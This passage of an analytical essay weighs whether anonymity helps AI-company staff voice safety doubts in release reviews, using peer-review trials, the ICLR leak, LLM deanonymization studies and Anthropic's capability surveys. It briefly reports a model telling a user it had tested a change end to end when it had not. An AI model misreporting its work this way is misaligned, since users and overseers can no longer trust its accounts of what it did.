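Godlee's article lists the fear that, without anonymity, junior reviewers would be less honest about senior colleagues' work. In *Transparency of peer review*, Karhulahti and Backe (2021) heard similar concerns when they interviewed the chief editors of 12 social science and humanities journals. One said that a protected reviewer "has a license to be more candid", and another doubted that open review would be fair to young researchers. In *Journal editors' perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals*, Glonti, Boutron and colleagues (2020) found similar views among 56 biomedical editors, who saw anonymity as a way to make critical comments easier.

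Editors read many reviews, so their opinion has some value, but they can't tell from a review whether the reviewer held something back.

The four trials could have tested the fear by comparing results by reviewers' rank, but none appears to have published that comparison. In 1999, van Rooyen and colleagues compared the two groups' ages, training and involvement in research, but only to check that the randomisation had worked. They also had too few refusals to analyse who had refused. The pooled fall in rejections could therefore come mostly from nervous junior doctors, mostly from professors protecting friendships, or equally from all reviewers.

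### What a refusal means

Journals record when a reviewer declines to sign, but a junior employee's similar choice not to comment goes unrecorded. In the 1999 trial, 44 of 125 reviewers declined when they would be named, against 29 of 125 when they would stay anonymous. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.0499), and the confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 24 percentage points. Naming may well have hardly mattered, or it may have put off nearly a quarter of the people invited.

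Refusals can also hide an effect on candour. Taking the 1999 figures at face value, 77 percent of reviewers would review anonymously and 65 percent would review under their names, so about one in six of those willing to review anonymously would decline if named. Suppose all of those people would have recommended rejection. Losing them would cut the rejection rate from 48 to 38 percent, even if the remaining reviewers wrote exactly what they would have written anonymously. The actual rate fell to about 40 percent. So the trial can't show whether being named made reviewers kinder or made the harsher ones decline.

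That is an extreme assumption, and other evidence suggests that many refusals had little to do with unwelcome opinions. Nine of the 44 who declined to be named said they did so mainly because they opposed open review in principle. The named group had only 15 more refusals than the anonymous one, so these nine could account for more than half of the difference. Some of them, though, may have cited principle when they were actually afraid.

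The psychiatry journal also collected unsigned reviews from people who had refused to join its trial. Their 57 reviews averaged 2.78 for quality, against 3.14 for the unsigned reviews of people who had joined. On this measure, a journal that insists on signatures doesn't lose its best reviewers. But constructive comments with examples raise the score, so a blunt two-line warning would score badly even if it was right, and a safety panel might badly need such a warning.

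The 55 percent refusal rate in the 2010 trial is hard to interpret because reviewers declined before they knew whether the journal might post their reports, and van Rooyen and colleagues could not calculate how many would have declined anyway. The refusals matter more because they left only people willing to risk publication in the trial, none of whom withdrew after learning which group they were in. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about how publicity affects people who are frightened of it.

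Voluntary signing has a similar problem. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, McNutt, Evans and colleagues (1990) asked reviewers to sign their reviews but did not require it, and 43 percent signed. Those who signed were more likely to recommend acceptance, according to Godlee's table. This may be because people prefer to sign favorable comments. If a company let staff choose whether to sign comments on a risk report, readers would probably soon treat an unsigned comment as a complaint, and colleagues might wonder who wrote it.

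### Guessing the author on a panel of eight

The content of an unsigned comment can still help identify its author. Suppose a panel has eight members, and an unsigned comment mentions that a safeguard test kept crashing until someone shortened the prompts. One member, Priya, helped with that test and would mention this detail with probability 0.6. Each of the other seven might have heard about it and would mention it with probability 0.05.

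Before reading the comment, a colleague might consider all eight equally likely to have written it, which gives Priya a probability of 1/8, or about 0.13. After reading it, the colleague should weigh each person by how likely they were to include the detail:

0.6 / (0.6 + 7 × 0.05) = 0.6 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63.

A single detail has raised the probability that Priya wrote the comment from 13 to 63 percent. Each further clue multiplies her weight. If the comment also contains a phrase that she is four times as likely to use as anyone else, her weight rises from 0.6 to 2.4 and the probability to 87 percent. If it appeared just after a meeting that makes her twice as likely as the others to have been writing then, the probability reaches 93 percent. These calculations assume that the clues are independent. The last two probabilities would be too high if, for instance, everyone who worked on the test had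 picked up the same phrase.

Colleagues have all of these clues. They read each other's messages every day and know who worked on which project, who was in yesterday's meeting and who is on holiday. A conference reviewer's fellow panel members usually have much less to go on. If 500 people are equally likely to have written a review, and it mentions a detail that one of them would include with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.05, the chance that this person wrote it is only about 2 percent. The protection comes mostly from the number of candidates. In a small subfield, where perhaps six people know the proof technique that the review criticises, a conference reviewer is not much better hidden than a company employee.

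Enlarging the panel helps only gradually. With 16 members instead of eight, the single detail still gives a 44 percent probability that Priya wrote the comment. Getting that below 10 percent would take more than 108 other people who might plausibly have written it.

Peer-review trials give a rough idea of how well people guess who wrote something, though they tested papers rather than reviews. Godlee cites four trials that removed authors' names from manuscripts. Reviewers still identified the authors correctly in 23 to 42 percent of cases. A paper gives more clues than a comment because it describes the authors' own work and often cites their earlier papers. But those reviewers were guessing among a whole field of researchers rather than eight colleagues.

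A wrong guess can also do harm. In the example, there is a 37 percent chance that someone other than Priya wrote the comment, but colleagues may blame her anyway. If she is known for raising doubts, they may attribute every unwelcome comment to her, including ones she disagrees with. She can't clear herself unless the real author comes forward. If comments were signed, she would answer only for what she wrote.

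Priya would most likely leave out the detail. She could write that "some of the testing may have been less robust than it looks", which anyone on the panel might have written. But that comment would be nearly useless, since nobody could check it. Weak anonymity may therefore produce more critical comments but less information, and a company that counted comments would think the scheme was working.

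### The OpenReview exposure

Anonymity can also fail all at once, as it did in November 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. ICLR ran its discussions on the OpenReview website, as the 2022 trial did. The organisers reported in *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* (2025) that a bug let people retrieve the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (meta-reviewers).

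The organisers learned of the bug at 10:09 on the morning of November 27, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. An hour after that, the organisers heard that a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was already circulating, with names for 45 percent of the conference's papers. By early the next morning, they had found someone naming reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

People used the names at once. The organisers learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. They also received reports that people might have known about the bug since November 11, so some of this pressure could have begun earlier in the discussion.

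ICLR froze the discussion the same day. It then restored every review and score to its pre-discussion state and gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. The new chairs had to judge papers from the reviews, the authors' replies and any discussion that had already happened. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026), the organisers wrote that threats and harassment had left reviewers "feeling pressured to change their scores". They banned offenders who belonged to the ICLR community and rejected their submissions, but many of the cases came from outside it.

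The organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that their approach had worked. This suggests that the conference as a whole wasn't badly distorted, but it can't show whether individual reviewers suffered or whether they will be as frank next time. Because the organisers froze reviews within hours, there is almost no record of how reviewers would have written once they knew their names were out. The episode is good evidence that some people will retaliate when they can, but it provides little evidence of how much anonymity had helped reviewers to be candid.

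The harm depended partly on timing. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on computational linguistics, also used OpenReview. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described the effect there as very minor, because reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the leak, so it could have influenced only a few late ones. Finishing reviews before a leak protects the decision on a paper, but does less to protect a reviewer from an angry author who now knows their name.

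Conferences tried to limit retaliation by threatening penalties. The Association for Computational Linguistics, in its *Statement from ACL and EACL 2026 Organizers*, warned that anyone who used or shared the names could face suspended accounts, rejected papers and bans lasting several years. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* said any exploitation of the leak would be a serious violation. Conferences can use such rules to punish someone who sends a threatening email, but they can do little about a professor who quietly declines to hire a student two years later.

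The BMJ's experience with open review was much calmer. The journal gave reviewers and authors a "yellow card" for confidentially reporting any harm from named reviewing, and according to van Rooyen and colleagues' 2010 paper, it received one report in nearly five years. Some people who suffered retaliation may not have recognised or reported it. Van Rooyen and colleagues also point out that general medicine draws on a wide pool of reviewers, who are less likely to be rivals. But BMJ reviewers also knew in advance that authors would see their names, so they could word their reports accordingly or decline to review, whereas ICLR's reviewers had written believing that authors would never find out who they were.

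A company has reason not to promise more anonymity than it can deliver, because an analyst who believes a false promise may write things she would never have signed, and end up worse off than if she had been promised nothing. Peer anonymity always carries some of this risk, because the company must keep a record of names for the decision-maker, and that record can leak through a bug, a wrongly shared document or a careless remark.

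### What language models can infer from text

A comment may identify its author even if the record of names never leaks. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, studied whether an anonymous review can be matched to a paper that the reviewer has written. Large conferences often require authors to review, so the same readers may have both documents. Matching them narrows the possible reviewers to one paper's authors.

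Wang and Luo used signed reviews from the F1000 publishing platform so that they could check their system's matches against the reviewers' real names. They removed the names and other direct clues from 298 reviews. For each review, the system ranked papers on related subjects, typically about 414 of them, using signs of shared expertise and writing style. With a stronger language model, the top-ranked match was correct considerably more often.

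| Where the reviewer's own paper ranked | Random ranking | Main system | With a stronger language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 34.6% | 56.4% |
| In the top ten | 5.3% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

These figures are high for text with no names in it, but the test was easier than real life because the reviewer's own paper was always in the list. Many real reviewers have no paper at the same conference. The reviews also came from fields where people sign their work, and people who expect to be named may write differently from those who want to stay hidden. The main system's first choice was wrong about two times in three, so anyone who acted on it would usually accuse the wrong person.

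In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model agent internet access and used it to identify people writing under pseudonyms. It identified users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and participants in interviews by Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that asks people about their use of AI. Its precision was high, and it matched what a human investigator could do in hours. The interviews are more like a company's staff survey than the Hacker News posts are, because participants were answering questions about themselves, and ordinary answers about their work helped identify them.

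Neither study tested comments on safety reports, and such comments may be only a few lines long. But an AI developer would have some advantages over the researchers. It has years of messages and documents by every employee, and a panel of eight is far smaller than a field of 414 papers. It is hard to say how accurate its guesses would be, and most companies presumably would not want to try. But candour depends on whether staff believe that someone could identify them. Employees of an AI developer are unusually well placed to know what its models can do, so a promise that nobody will try to identify them may reassure them less than it would people elsewhere.

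### Rewriting comments with a model

The company could have a language model rewrite each comment before anyone reads it, which should remove much of the writer's personal style. If Priya's turn of phrase disappears, the probability that she wrote the comment falls from 87 percent back to 63 percent, leaving timing aside. The company could hide the timing by releasing all comments together.

The remaining 63 percent comes from what she knows, and rewriting her sentences doesn't change that. Wang and Luo report that reviews could still be linked to the reviewers' own papers after AI rewriting had suppressed the stylistic clues, as one would expect if expertise also identifies people.

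The model could also blur the facts, for example by replacing the crashing test and the shortened prompts with "some tests may not have run as planned". Priya would still write something like that with probability 0.6, but now each of the seven others might too, say with probability 0.4. The chance that she is the author drops to 0.6 / (0.6 + 7 × 0.4), or about 18 percent, close to the 13 percent for a comment with no clues. But the panel no longer knows which test to look at, because the details that pointed to Priya were also the ones that made the comment useful.

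Rewriting can also distort a judgment. A model asked for neutral prose might turn "I would not release this" into "further work before release may be advisable", which is a different opinion. It might also remove a hedge, so that a suspicion reads like a finding. Priya could catch these errors if she approved the new version before it went out, but this takes time, and junior staff may hesitate to insist on blunt wording that a machine has just softened. The company would have to rewrite everyone's comments, because if only the worried people used the tool, its bland style would make their comments stand out. And the original text would pass through another system, which might keep a copy with her name attached.

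For facts that someone can check, a question may work better than a blurred statement. Priya could ask, "Did every safeguard test finish, and did anyone change the prompts along the way?" Any careful reader might ask that, so it does little to identify her, yet an honest answer would reveal the whole problem. This works only if the team under review answers honestly or the panel checks the logs itself. A question also can't replace an opinion. If Priya thinks the tests all ran properly and the model is still too dangerous to release, she has to say so, and her reasons may well reveal who she is.

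## What changes when the panel members are employees

An employee who annoys a director has to face him at the next meeting, and he may have a say in her pay, whereas a conference reviewer usually works at a different university from the professor she annoys. Hiding the employee's name can reduce these risks. But she may also have seen how the company handles objections and concluded that it ignores them, and anonymity does nothing to change that.

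### Fear and futility

A simple rule captures the choice she faces. An employee speaks up if

p × V > q × C,

where p is the chance that her comment changes the decision and V is how much she would value that change. On the other side, q is the chance that someone who could harm her works out that she wrote it, and C is what that would cost her. Fear is a large q × C. Futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing, is a p close to zero.

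Taken literally, the rule implies that perfect anonymity (q = 0) would make everyone speak who thought they had any chance at all of being heard. That can't be right, because a useful comment takes time to write. So the cost side needs another term, E, for effort:

p × V > q × C + E.

Suppose an analyst values a better decision at 100, in arbitrary units, and thinks her comment has a 5 percent chance of bringing it about. Her expected gain from commenting is 5. The effort of writing the comment counts as a loss of 1, and she would lose another 10 if her director learned that she had objected. If she has to sign, her expected loss is 11, so she stays silent. If anonymity cuts the chance of identification to 20 percent, her expected loss falls to 3 and she comments.

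Her colleague is just as frightened, but he has watched management overrule the last several objections and thinks he has a 0.5 percent chance of changing anything. His expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the effort of writing. He would stay silent even if nobody could ever identify him.

Anonymity can also reduce p. A decision-maker may take an unsigned concern less seriously because he can't tell whether the writer ran the test or only heard about it. Suppose removing the name lowers the chance that a comment changes the decision from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. The frightened analyst then stays silent with or without anonymity. An engineer who would lose only 3 if identified would have spoken under her own name, but she stays silent when comments are anonymous.

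| Employee | Signed: expected gain and cost | Anonymous: expected gain and cost | Effect of hiding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened analyst | 5 and 11 | 5 and 3 | She starts to speak |
| Discouraged colleague | 0.5 and 11 | 0.5 and 3 | None |
| Frightened analyst, if unsigned comments count for less | 5 and 11 | 1.5 and 3 | None |
| Engineer with little to fear, if unsigned comments count for less | 5 and 4 | 1.5 and 1.6 | She stops speaking |

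If effort is negligible, anonymity encourages people to speak only when it reduces the chance of identification, q, by a larger proportion than the chance of changing the decision, p. In the example, anonymity cuts q to a fifth, so it would discourage people from speaking only if it cut p by more than four fifths.

The rule leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that someone else will speak. Only the employee who speaks bears any personal consequences, while everyone benefits from a better decision, so if five people have noticed the same fault, each may wait for another to report it. The rule also implies that an employee who thinks the release could cause a catastrophe should speak even if she has only a tiny chance of changing the decision, because V would be so large. Some people in that position presumably still say nothing, perhaps because they doubt their own judgment or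 aren't weighing harms against benefits at all.

### Larger or smaller than at a conference

Anonymity could plausibly increase candor more in a company than at a conference, because employees have more to lose and so more fear for anonymity to remove. But the effect could also be smaller, because employees have less reason to believe that anonymity will hold, and because it doesn't change their sense that speaking up is futile.

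Both arguments fit into one calculation, which leaves out effort and assumes that people's expected gains from speaking are spread evenly from 0 to 20. At a conference, a reviewer might lose 2 if colleagues saw who wrote an unwelcome comment. With names visible, the 90 percent of reviewers whose expected gain is above 2 speak. If hiding names brings the chance of identification close to zero, nearly all reviewers speak, an increase of about 10 percentage points.

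In a company, the loss might be 10, so only half of the staff speak under their own names. If staff believe that anonymity cuts the chance of identification to 20 percent, those with expected gains above 2 will speak. That group is 90 percent of staff, an increase of 40 points. If they think colleagues would still identify them 90 percent of the time, the increase is only 5 points. Anonymity has a bigger effect in the company than at the conference as long as staff put the chance of identification below 80 percent. Even on a panel of eight, where a detail might identify the author 63 percent of the time, the increase would be about 18 points.

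Anonymity can lose its effect when staff think speaking up is futile. If they have learned from experience to expect gains between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 20, nobody speaks under their own name or with a 20 percent chance of being identified.

These figures are invented, but they show why the 2022 conference trial can't settle whether anonymity would make employees more or less candid. Junior reviewers there posted about as often with names hidden as with names visible, perhaps because they had little to fear even when named. A company would have to find out what its own staff believe about p, q and C, and staff who distrust its surveys may not answer honestly.

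### What employees say about their own silence

Most of the evidence on employees comes from organisational research on voice, which means raising concerns or suggestions with people who could act on them. Much of this research consists of interviews and surveys, which can show what people think keeps them quiet but not what would happen if a company removed that obstacle.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85 percent remembered a time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Asked why, 30 percent mentioned fear that others would see them badly, for example as a troublemaker, and about as many feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

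So people mentioned futility about as often as fear of retaliation, and their most common fear was social. An analyst may worry less about losing her job than about being seen as a complainer. Anonymity, if it works, protects her from both. But 40 people are too few to rank the reasons reliably, since one person makes a difference of 2.5 percentage points. People may also rather blame managers for not listening than admit they were afraid.

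Detert and Edmondson (2011) suggest that employees often stay silent without any calculation. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, which drew on interviews at a large corporation and later surveys, they identified five unspoken rules that people bring to work. According to these rules, employees should have solid data or a solution before speaking, assume that the boss feels attached to whatever they want to criticise, avoid embarrassing the boss in public, avoid going over the boss's head, and expect speaking up to harm their careers. People who believed these rules more strongly reported staying silent more, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other influences such as the boss's behaviour.

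Anonymity weakens the reason for the last of these rules but does much less about the first. If a junior analyst has learned never to raise a problem without proof, she will probably keep a vague unease about a model to herself whether or not she has to give her name. This is a serious problem for release reviews, where early warnings are often vague. A manager could do more about it by asking for half-formed worries than by hiding names.

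Morrison, who also worked on the 2003 interviews, later reviewed the field in *Employee Voice and Silence* (2023). She treats two judgments as central, whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. These correspond roughly to the two sides of the rule above. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), found that the two judgments matter for different things. Employees who believed they had influence spoke up more often, while those who felt safe were less likely to hold something back. If this is right, making people feel safer may lead them to share doubts they already have without making them look for new ones.

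All of this evidence is correlational. Feeling safe may lead employees to speak up more, or employees may feel safe because they spoke up before and nothing bad happened. Confidence may also make people both feel safer and speak up more. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes only how safe it is to speak up.

### Deniability in a Bangladeshi garment company

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath, 2023) reports an experiment with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The researchers surveyed workers by phone about harassment by managers and randomly varied how they asked the questions.

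Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the researchers used a method they call hard garbling, in which a computer records a random share of "no" answers as complaints. Workers know this in advance. Their names stay on the records, but a manager who saw a complaint next to a worker's name couldn't tell whether she had made it or the computer had.

The researchers can still work out how many workers complained, because they know how many answers the computer changes. Suppose 1,000 workers take part, 60 say yes, and the computer turns a fifth of the 940 "no" answers into complaints. That adds 188 false complaints, for a total of 248. If y is the recorded share of complaints and g is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes, the true share is

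(y − g) / (1 − g) = (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.06,

or 60 in 1,000. Yet only 60 of the 248 recorded complaints are real, so a manager who punished everyone on the list would be wrong about three times in four.

Garbling led to much more reporting. A rise of 290 percent means nearly four times as many reports. The second column of figures below comes from applying the increases to the direct rates.

| Behaviour by managers | Direct question | With garbling | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points |
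|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 5.8% | About 290% | 4.3 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 6.7% | About 270% | 4.9 |
| Threats | 9.9% | About 14.4% | About 45% | 4.5 |

On these figures, roughly three quarters of the workers who would report physical or sexual harassment under garbling did not report it when asked directly. This is the best workplace evidence covered here that fear suppresses true answers and that changing the procedure can elicit them.

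The figures call for some caution because the three increases were almost the same in percentage points. That would also happen if about one worker in twenty answered carelessly because she knew the computer might change her answer anyway. Fear seems the more likely explanation, given how dangerous it can be for a garment worker to accuse a manager, but the researchers had no independent record of what managers had done.

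They also tried two milder measures, having the interviewer build rapport with the worker first and removing the identifier of the worker's team from her responses. Neither significantly increased reporting. Removing the team identifier is closer to what a company does when it takes names off comments. But a worker whom an interviewer has just phoned knows the interviewer has her number, so removing her team identifier may not have made her feel much safer. In terms of the rule, it reduced the information in the record but may not have reduced q as she perceived it. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the contrast with garbling supports the argument that weak anonymity does little to increase candor inside a company.

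Some of this may apply to an AI developer. An engineer who fears her director is in far less danger than a garment worker, so anonymity has less fear to remove. The workers were also reporting their own experiences, which they knew better than anyone, whereas a junior analyst has to report a judgment she may doubt. Answering a survey question takes almost no effort, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who keep quiet because writing a proper objection seems pointless.

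Garbling would work for a yes-or-no question such as "Do you think this model is safe enough to release?", but only with enough people. If about a third of staff privately had doubts, a garbled survey of 200 would estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points. With 16 respondents, the margin would be about 30 points, making the estimate almost useless. The method also doesn't collect explanations, so a company might learn that a third of its staff are worried without learning why.

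### The Federal Reserve after 1993

Hansen, McMahon and Prat studied the opposite change, in which committee members lost some privacy. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), they analysed what members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said at meetings while Alan Greenspan was chairman. Staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then wiped. In late 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that years of transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

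Each meeting had two main parts. Members first gave their views on the economy, in remarks they could prepare in advance, and then debated what to do about interest rates. To measure what each person talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into subjects based on which ones tend to appear together.

They then compared how newer and longer-serving members changed after 1993. A newer member has more of a reputation to build, so the prospect of publication should affect her more. The comparison also removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's speech by the same amount, such as a recession.

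After 1993, newer members covered a wider range of subjects in the discussion of the economy and cited more data. They had apparently prepared more, now that outsiders would eventually read what they said. In the debate on interest rates, they became more cautious, speaking less often, keeping to fewer subjects and talking more like Greenspan. Earlier work by Meade and Stasavage (2008) had found that members in general voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

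Exposure therefore seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more conformist. To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether the subjects a member raised came up later in what others said, including Greenspan. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so they conclude that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. This assumes that influential contributions are useful, but a well-prepared remark may also spread easily because it fits what the chairman already thinks. Nobody knows whether the committee set better interest rates.

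For a release review, the difference between the two parts of a Fed meeting matters more than the net effect of exposure. Exposure seemed to help in the first part, which resembles staff commenting on the evidence, such as whether a test covered the right attacks. When staff comment on whether to release the model, their task is more like the second part, where exposure seemed to hurt. A company that hid every name might therefore get more candid opinions about release from staff who had read the evidence less carefully.

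The Fed evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because only one committee went through the change, and only once. In February 1994 the Fed also began announcing its rate decisions immediately, and if that affected newer members more than others, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the transcripts. The newcomers were also governors of the Fed or presidents of its regional banks, so they were not junior in any ordinary sense. Their colleagues could always see who was talking, and the change was that the public would be able to read what they said.

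### Five worried answers at Anthropic

The most detailed public record of what happened to staff opinions at an AI developer comes from early 2026, when Anthropic was deciding which safeguards its Claude Opus 4.6 model needed. One threshold in its policy at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

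The survey asked whether, with three months of work on the surrounding tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already", explaining that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that all five either had had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 of 16.

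Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Someone who thinks a model can't manage a week's work with help should not also think it can replace a researcher, and any careful surveyor would ask about the inconsistency. Anthropic also published the original answers, without which outsiders could not have questioned the summary. It described the case that the model was below the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and prepared the extra report on sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required.

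The company was less careful a few weeks later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and its summary of the survey left out the five original answers. METR, the outside evaluator that reviewed this part of the report, learned from Anthropic that one of those five people had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

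METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that assumed Anthropic would correct the count, also raised the possibility that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR classed the possible pressure as a minor issue. It had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

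Following up with only one side can distort a count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question and thought the model was close to the threshold. Nobody asked them, so their answers stood. When a company checks only the worrying answers, the count of worried staff can fall but can't rise. Contacting all sixteen, or a random selection from both groups, would have removed this bias with little extra work.

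Other features of the survey could have nudged people before anyone contacted them. METR noted that the survey's title referred to the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and that the table containing the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", meant a chance of less than 50 percent. An employee who privately put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent, so the survey could not have detected whether people were understating their estimates within that range.

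Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had sincerely said no, up to about 17 percent of its technical staff could have disagreed. Anthropic instead chose them deliberately, to include more than the model's heaviest users. That makes sense, but it leaves the wider opinion of staff even less certain.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research. So the five original answers were probably wrong about what the model could do, but that doesn't show whether the five people were candid.

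The five may have misread the question or changed their minds, as Anthropic reported, or some may have given in while privately keeping their view. Anthropic has not reported asking them again confidentially.

None of this measures the effect of anonymity. Anthropic knew whom to contact, so somebody could link the first answers to names, and the follow-up conversations weren't anonymous either. The setting and the amount of explanation also changed at the same time between the two. Anthropic didn't publish the respondents' ranks, so readers can't tell whether any of the five was junior. An anonymous survey would have protected the respondents from a follow-up, but it would also have prevented Anthropic from asking what they meant.

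### How Anthropic has asked since

For its next survey, in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but that it had not held one this time.

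Five of the 18 respondents (28 percent) gave worried answers, close to the 31 percent who did so about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. Publishing the answers as given, with the company's doubts beside them, is better for candour because nobody had to defend a reply to a colleague, but it makes the results less accurate if the five had misunderstood, which nobody tried to find out. METR published advice in May, after the Mythos Preview survey, recommending more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1 percent.

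The survey also mattered less by then. Under Anthropic's revised policy, the question was whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and a model that could replace only an entry-level researcher would fall well short of that. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the key judgment, drawing on conversations with employees and observations of how they worked. This process gives less protection than a survey to a junior engineer who thinks the model is more capable than management believes. She would have to tell the officer, or someone who talks to the officer, and she might not know that a casual conversation was being used in a safety decision.

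When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, it again gave its own staff's day-to-day use of the model as the most significant factor. It supported this with examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. In one, the model told a user that it had tested a change end to end when it had not. Such records depend less on candour than opinions do, because the mistake is in the log whether or not the employee felt able to report it. But somebody still has to choose which examples to publish, and choosing failures will make a model look less capable than choosing successes would.

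Opinions seem to have shifted since. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. He doesn't make clear how Anthropic asked them or whether anyone followed up. The change may reflect better models, so it can't be read as a sign that staff had become more candid.

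### Doubts told to a reporter

In November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and quoted them without names. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

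The companies disputed little of this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report doesn't establish that these people told a reporter what they couldn't tell their employers. Mills describes debates inside the companies about whether to release future models or train them at all, so at least some of the doubts had already come up at work. Her sources may have repeated what they had said in meetings under their own names, in which case their candour gap was zero. Some of them also worked outside the two companies.

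If they had held back at work, the reason may have been futility more than fear. An employee who thinks that executives are out of touch may see little point in telling them again, and may expect a news story to have more effect. Talking to a reporter changes both sides of the rule, because it hides the speaker from the employer, which lowers q, and adds public pressure, which may raise p. Even if a source told Axios something she had never said at work, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from anonymity.

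The report also has no comparison group. Mills did not interview a random sample of staff, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two companies with thousands of employees could supply more than two dozen sources even if serious doubts were rare. The report is good evidence that such doubts exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

Not everyone with such doubts needed anonymity. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. But he is senior and was quoting an essay by the chief executive on slowing frontier AI development, so he was not taking the same kind of risk as a first-year engineer who disagreed with the chief executive.

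## What anonymity costs, and other ways to protect a junior view

An employee who takes her doubts to a reporter anonymously may feel safer, but her company's panel can't ask her what she saw. Hiding names inside a release review could cause similar problems. Reviewers might write ruder or lazier comments, questions might go unanswered, and nobody could credit a reviewer for being right. Colleagues might give less weight to an unsigned claim, and after a bad release there might be no record of who had warned of what. Researchers have tested for only some of these problems, and a company can avoid most of them by choosing carefully who sees the names.

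### What a panel might lose

Researchers have measured rudeness more directly than any other drawback of anonymity, and the 2022 trial found little sign of it. Rastogi and colleagues cite older laboratory work in which anonymous groups behaved more impulsively. At the conference, however, the meta-reviewers could see who wrote each post, which may have kept people civil. The trial therefore can't show how a panel would behave if the decision-maker didn't know the names either.

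The evidence on effort is mixed. In 2022, reviewers in anonymous discussions rated one another's effort slightly higher than those in named discussions did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewers in the psychiatry trial, however, spent about 24 minutes longer on signed reviews, and newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee cited more data once they knew the public would read their words. Perhaps people prepare more when outsiders will see their names. If so, reviewers may put in nearly as much effort when a company hides their names only from colleagues.

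A panel can't ask follow-up questions only if comments go one way, as in a suggestion box. Reviewers in the anonymous discussions of 2022 could reply to each other, and a company could use similar software. Follow-up is harder when the answer would identify the author. For example, perhaps only two people could know which test crashed.

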